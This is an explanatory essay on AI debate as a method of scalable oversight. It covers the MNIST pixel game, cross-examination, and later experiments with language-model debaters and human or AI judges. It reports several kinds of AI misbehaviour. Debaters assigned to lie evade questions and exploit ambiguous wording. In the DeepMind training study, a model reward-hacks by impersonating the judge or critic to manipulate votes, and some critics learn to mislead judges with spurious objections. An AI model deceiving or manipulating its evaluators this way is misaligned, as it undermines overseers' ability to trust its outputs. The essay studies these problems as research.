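A reader of the user's account replied that debaters could give exact color values instead of words such as "medium gray". Even a small difference is then a provable lie, and the judge only has to compare numbers. This solves the problem of shades but makes descriptions very long. A color photograph of 512 by 512 pixels has three values per pixel, or 786,432 values, which would take about nine days to read out at one per second. The user pointed out that if the debaters could talk for as long as they liked, both could dictate the whole picture,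 and the honest one would be sure to win after each had named one of the other's pixels for the judge to check. Debate is supposed to help when the judge's time is limited.

Exact pixel values also protect against a subtler trick, in which the liar describes a copy of the photograph with slightly altered shades that make a classifier mistake the cat for a dog. People usually still see the cat, so this is mainly a danger when the judge is a machine.

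### When players agree on every pixel

Even exact pixel values do not help when the players agree on them but disagree about what they show. For example, if the picture is of a black cat, a liar can claim that a dark patch of chest fur is the nose of a chocolate Labrador. The honest player agrees that the patch is dark, so revealing its pixels would not refute the lie.

A second pixel sometimes helps the judge interpret the first. In one game, a player revealed a pixel that supposedly belonged to a pupil. Its value was about 64 out of 255, rather light for a pupil but not impossible. The other player revealed a neighboring pixel with a value of about 8, which showed the judge what the real pupil looked like. Neither player had lied about a color. The second pixel was useful because the judge already knew that pupils are very dark.

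When the judge lacks such knowledge, the debaters' knowledge can decide the game. The user once argued truthfully for a tortoiseshell cat and gained an advantage by explaining that dogs never have that coloring. A judge who knew nothing about coats could not have told whether the user had made up this rule, because revealing pixels can show that some fur is orange but not that dogs never have that pattern. In another game, with the user as judge, both players agreed on a coloring that occurs only in dogs. The player arguing for a cat conceded this decisive fact, apparently without knowing that cats never have that coloring.

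The reader who had suggested exact values replied that an honest debater could sometimes teach the judge, for instance by pointing to a passage in a textbook. The judge could then check evidence about animals in general as well as evidence about the photograph. The reader had no solution for cases with no such source.

A liar can also offer several misleading interpretations at once. For example, a liar might give five arguments that the picture shows a dog when the honest player can disprove only one. Irving and colleagues want judges to rule against a player once a single flaw is exposed, however many other arguments that player has made. They admit that this may feel unnatural, and that a judge might still believe a player's persuasive argument after a weaker one has been disproved.

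The clearest case of debaters disagreeing about the animal without disputing any pixel was a game about a drawing that could have been a cat or a dog. (The user heard about this game secondhand.) One debater thought it was a cat and the other thought it was a dog, but each believed that the coin had made them the liar, so each argued against their own opinion. They could agree that the drawing had huge, round pupils like a dog's, a pink, triangular nose like a cat's, and pointed ears. They could also agree that the fur looked more like a dog's, though it might just have been wet.

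The reader thought debaters should give probabilities in such cases and defend them with probabilistic arguments, but found the original paper too vague about what those debates would look like. This kind of ambiguity is hard to avoid outside games. For example, two advisers might agree on every measurement of a new drug's effects and still disagree about whether it would lengthen people's lives.

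### Claims that a player has to stand by

Kovařík and Carey think that high-level claims are critical to debate's success, because they create commitments. In their example, one player says that a brown patch in the middle of the picture is a dog's ear. The other says that it is a collar on a white cat. Each description has consequences for the surrounding pixels, and the players continue until one of them makes a claim that fails in one of three ways:

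- It contradicts the player's own answer, as when someone arguing for a dog mentions whiskers that only a cat would have.
- It contradicts something the player said earlier.
- It is specific enough for the judge to check, and it is false.

Only the last of these uses up a pixel. The judge can spot the other two by listening, which is how Red beat Blue in the debate about the puppy.

Kovařík and Carey expect consistency to favor the player who describes the true state of the world. An honest player can read every answer off the photograph, and true statements about one photograph can't contradict each other. A liar has to make each new statement fit all the earlier ones. Ten statements form 45 pairs that might clash, and 20 statements form 190, so the difficulty of lying grows faster than the length of the debate.

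In the digit game, players revealed pixels without saying which stroke they belonged to, so they could not later contradict themselves about it. The liar committed only to the digit named at the start. Even that made lying much harder, which suggests that a liar who had to explain each pixel might have done worse still. Kovařík and Carey's model also lacks claims about what pixels show. They propose adding them through a Bayesian network, a diagram of how facts affect each other's probability, so that the claim "this is an ear" would raise or lower the probability of particular pixels. They warn that such networks are hard to obtain and take a lot of computation to use.

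Commitments are useful only if a player can't get out of them. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates that people held at OpenAI in late 2019 about tricky physics problems, such as what happens to the water level when an ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. Because the debates had no fixed structure, the liar could often ignore a question or pretend not to understand it. When the honest player asked about ice of uneven density, for example, the liar asked what "varying" meant and changed the subject. Liars also exploited ambiguous wording by claiming to have meant whatever suited them at that point. The debates did not work reliably even when intelligent, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

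Barnes and colleagues responded with a form of cross-examination. A debater may question several copies of the opponent, who cannot communicate with each other, and quote their answers to the judge. A liar must then either settle every detail in advance, which gives the honest debater a definite flaw to attack, or risk having the copies contradict each other. AI systems can be copied exactly, and people can approximate the procedure by debating in teams of two. Cross-examination seemed to help with ambiguity, but it is less clear that it helps against another tactic they saw, in which the liar broke the problem down in a misleading way and then made claims that were each true.

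## What does the pixel game leave out?

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues called the MNIST results promising but asked whether debate's central assumption holds "outside domains of easily fact-checkable statements". They also asked whether people can judge a debate accurately when the debaters are better than them at persuasion and deception. The digit game could not answer either question, because each move revealed a fact and the players never spoke to the judge.

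### A judge that cannot follow the reasoning

The judge in the 2018 experiment lacked information, but a judge can also have all the information and not see what follows from it. If a reader has a complete proof with a mistake on page 40, a debater has nothing left to reveal. The debater has to explain the mistake, and the reader has to understand the explanation.

Kenton and colleagues studied both situations in 2024, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and four language models as judges. For some questions, only the debaters could read the article that contained the answer. They could quote from it, and a program verified each quotation, so they could choose quotations but not fake them, just as players in the pixel game can choose pixels but not fake them. For other questions, on subjects such as mathematics and logic, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

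When the article was hidden, debate made every judge except the weakest more accurate than answering without the article. All the judges did better still when they could read the article themselves, just as the pixel judge would have done better with the whole image. When nothing was hidden, the results were mixed:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | less accurate |
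| GPT-3.5 | more accurate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | less accurate |

Better debaters also helped the judge more when the article was hidden. Much of debate's early success with language models may therefore have come from giving the judge information, as in the pixel game. But these models are weak by current standards, and nobody had trained them to debate or to judge debates.

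Newer models have done better with nothing hidden from the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. A strong model proposed a solution, and the same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed with it. After two rounds of argument, a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

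The experimenters scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions. If 70% of the solutions are correct and a judge accepts all of them, it is right 70% of the time, but its macro-F1 is 41% because it never rejects an incorrect one.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1 with a critic (points) |
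|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The changes in the last two rows are not statistically significant, and the larger Qwen pair's gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. On the programming problems, giving the judge a second unopposed advocate did not close the gap, so the pair's gain did not come just from giving the judge more to read.

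The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims. In the three successful pairs, the judges worked through the problem themselves in most of the correct verdicts that the experimenters reviewed. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, when it tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of testing it. The successful pairs were also the most capable, so with only five pairs, the experimenters could not separate the effects of these two conditions from the effect of general ability.

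These results are evidence that debate can help a judge that has all the information. They are weaker evidence that honesty beats lying, because the critic could agree with a correct solution and so never had to lie. The rebuttals also contributed little. In the successful pairs, removing them left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged, so most of the benefit came from one good second opinion.

### Evidence that the judge only hears about

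In the hidden coin flip example, the judge can only guess, because the liar can copy any claim the honest agent makes. Debates about real questions often depend on evidence that the judge hears about but cannot inspect. Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, tested such debates with images. Two models that could see an image each wrote a description of it and argued for two rounds about a question. The judge, a text-only model, read the descriptions and arguments but never saw any part of the image.

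The questions ranged from simple yes-or-no questions to college-level problems. Four models debated in pairs, only on questions where the two disagreed. The table shows how often each model was right on those questions by itself, and how often the judge was right after hearing that model alone or in a debate.

| Model | Model's own answer | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
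| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |

A judge choosing between the two answers at random would have been right about 40% of the time. The blind judge did much better, so the descriptions and arguments must have contained information about who was right. Debate's advantage over consultancy was large for the weaker models but only 0.6 points for the best one.

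The judge could do better than guess partly because neither model was assigned to lie, as one was in the 2018 game. Adhikari and Lapata let each model defend the answer it had already given, so the false claims in these debates were mostly mistakes. A mistaken model may reveal its error, for example by giving a description that doesn't fit its answer, and the judge had instructions to look for such contradictions. Both models could be wrong, and on multiple-choice questions the judge could reject both answers.

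A deliberate liar would describe a made-up image that supported its answer. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model can mislead the judge with a false description. They suggest giving the judge partial access to the image, which would restore something like the revealed pixel. The experiment therefore does not overturn the argument about the coin.

The verdicts were still accurate enough to be useful for training. Adhikari and Lapata trained two models on the judge's explanations, without true labels, and tested them on a set of questions left out of training. Average accuracy rose from 45.3% to 52.1% for the weaker model and from 63.2% to 67.5% for the stronger one. Explanations from consultancy helped the stronger model less and made the weaker one worse.

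### Debaters that have to learn

The players in the pixel game used search and learned nothing from one image to the next. The original proposal is to train debaters, which adds two risks. Training may fail to find an honest strategy even when one would win, and debaters may learn tricks that work on the judge regardless of the question.

For *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train a language model to play both sides of a debate. As Alice, it solved a competition-style mathematics problem, and as Bob, it argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in favor, and Bob's was the rest. The researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison where they trained on them directly.

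| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge that also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by only about two points, but this was 45% of the gap between training on the judge's rewards and training on the true answers. Debate's advantage grew later in training. Without Bob, Alice's accuracy fell while the rewards kept rising, because Alice was learning to manipulate the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of Alice's solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or Bob. With Bob, accuracy stayed near its peak, which helps in practice because people who lack the true answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

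The result depended on limiting Bob to 150 words. Without a limit, Bob's critiques grew long, and Bob won almost every game whether or not Alice was right. The DeepMind researchers also discuss concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who found that training improved a model's solutions while its critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections, so answers can improve even when one debater is dishonest.

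In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob for persuading the judge of the true verdict. Bob learned slowly, even though another version of Bob, trained to classify solutions, learned to tell correct ones from incorrect ones accurately. The honest player in the pixel game did not have this difficulty, because it could keep trying pixels on the judge until it found some that persuaded it.

Training runs are expensive, so in 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment used a substitute called best-of-n, in which a model writes n answers and a program keeps the one the judge rates highest. For each question, the group generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, about 52,500 pieces of text. These formed a game tree like the one in the pixel experiment, with arguments as moves, and let the group vary how carefully each player chose.

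The main tests used 28 questions in programming, grid puzzles and formal mathematical proof. When the judge chose among solutions without hearing a critic, stronger selection improved accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points but reduced it on the programming problems. Adding a critic fixed the drop in programming accuracy. But picking the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one made no measurable difference to accuracy, and neither did optimizing the rebuttals. A stronger opponent also barely improved the agent's answers in the 2026 pixel study.

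The DeepMind researchers, by contrast, found in preliminary experiments that a critic that did not learn along with Alice gave no improvement over having no critic. The results probably differ because picking the best of ten or twenty answers puts much less pressure on a critic than a long training run, in which Alice has time to learn how to get past a fixed critic. Arcadia Alignment also suspects that optimizing the critic may start to matter under more pressure. Its sample was too small to detect modest gains, and best-of-n cannot reveal tricks that a model learns on one question and uses on another, because it treats each question separately.

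### One known answer out of ten

Every MNIST image has a single accepted label, so the experimenters always knew which player was honest. The later studies used code and mathematics for the same reason. But their researchers hope to use debate for tasks such as judging research ideas, planning experiments or weighing values, which may have no label to compare with. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* warns that a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones on such tasks. Neither that paper nor *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested debate on them.

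Labels can be misleading even for checkable tasks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that, during preparation for its programming experiments, debates about one popular collection of problems exposed mismatches between the instructions and the tests meant to check them, so a debater could be right about the task and still lose points.

In mathematics, the label usually covers only the final answer, which may be right even when the reasoning is wrong. Suppose Bob finds a real mistake in the fourth line of Alice's solution. The judge still has to work out whether the final answer is correct, perhaps by solving the whole problem. This removes part of debate's appeal, which is that a judge should only have to check one small step. The problem could not arise with digits, because the players gave no reasoning.

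The pixel game has only ten possible answers, so the experimenters could test the true answer against all nine false ones. An open question has no complete list of false answers, so an honest debater that beats every lie the experimenters thought of may still lose to another.

The digits are also distinct, so a player that claims a 6 cannot later say it meant something close to a 5. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the two debaters had to defend opposing statements about technology. The experimenters required each to keep to a consistent line of reasoning, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have reworded their positions until both said the same thing.

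### A judge with opinions

The pixel judge was a program with no opinion about an image before the game started, whereas people often have opinions about the question they are judging. To study the effect of these opinions, the same experimenters recruited people to judge debates about ten developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic, for instance that such aircraft had never existed. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for a true statement and another for a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

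The judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single model argued for one of the statements, which was sometimes the false one, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. These results are encouraging for debate, because one debater had to defend a falsehood and the debaters had no hidden article or image to reveal to the judges. But 57.6% is not much better than chance. The percentages imply 92 judges, so the result is only about one and a half standard errors above 50%.

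Combining several people's verdicts and giving more weight to confident judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were also right more often, 74% of the time compared with 61% for all judges.

AI judges gained less from debate. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, although that drop was not statistically significant. When the experimenters told Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a false belief, debate made it slightly less accurate still. The experimenters suggest that debate helps most when it gives a judge information it lacks, and less when the judge has to give up a belief. If so, the pixel game tested debate under favorable conditions, since its judge lacked information and had no mistaken belief to give up.

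Human judges are also less consistent than a frozen classifier, which always gives the same verdict on the same pixels. This could matter a great deal in training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* shows theoretically that even slightly unreliable feedback can cause a disproportionate loss of accuracy. It also finds that having the agents compete can be worse than having them cooperate.

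None of these experiments answers Leike and colleagues' question about debaters with superior powers of persuasion. Claude Opus 4.5 knew more about the topics than its human judges did, but the experimenters had not trained it to deceive them. The DeepMind researchers did train debaters to win, but the judge was another language model.

### Which omissions can a toy test justify?

The pixel game deliberately leaves out most of the complications of a debate in words to isolate one condition, a contest between equally capable players who can select true evidence but not fake it. If the 2018 players had argued in words before a human judge and the liar had won, nobody could have told whether lying was easier, the debaters were unskilled or the judge was biased. Arcadia Alignment gives a similar reason for starting with checkable tasks: if debate training does not help on those, it almost certainly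 won't help on vaguer ones.

This is a good defense of using search instead of training, since search estimates what the rules allow without depending on whether debaters would learn to play well. The defense also applies to the known labels, which the experimenters needed to score the games, and to the ten possible answers, which let them test every lie.

The pixel game is not a simpler version of judging an argument the judge can't follow, because hiding pixels poses a different problem. Kenton and colleagues found that debate could help when information was hidden from the judge but did little for a judge that already had all of it. The game also fails as a simplification of judging evidence secondhand. Debaters can't fake pixels, so the game excludes the lies that make such evidence hard to judge. Using a classifier instead of a person is partly defensible because it made thousands of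 identical trials possible. But we can learn little from a classifier's blind spots, such as the masks that make it misread a digit, about how a person with a mistaken belief responds to a persuasive liar.

A toy test could also isolate missing reasoning. The judge would see a whole puzzle with ten possible answers, one of them known to be right. Two equally strong debaters would argue, and one would have to defend a wrong answer. The code and logic study came close to this design, but its critic never had to defend a wrong answer.
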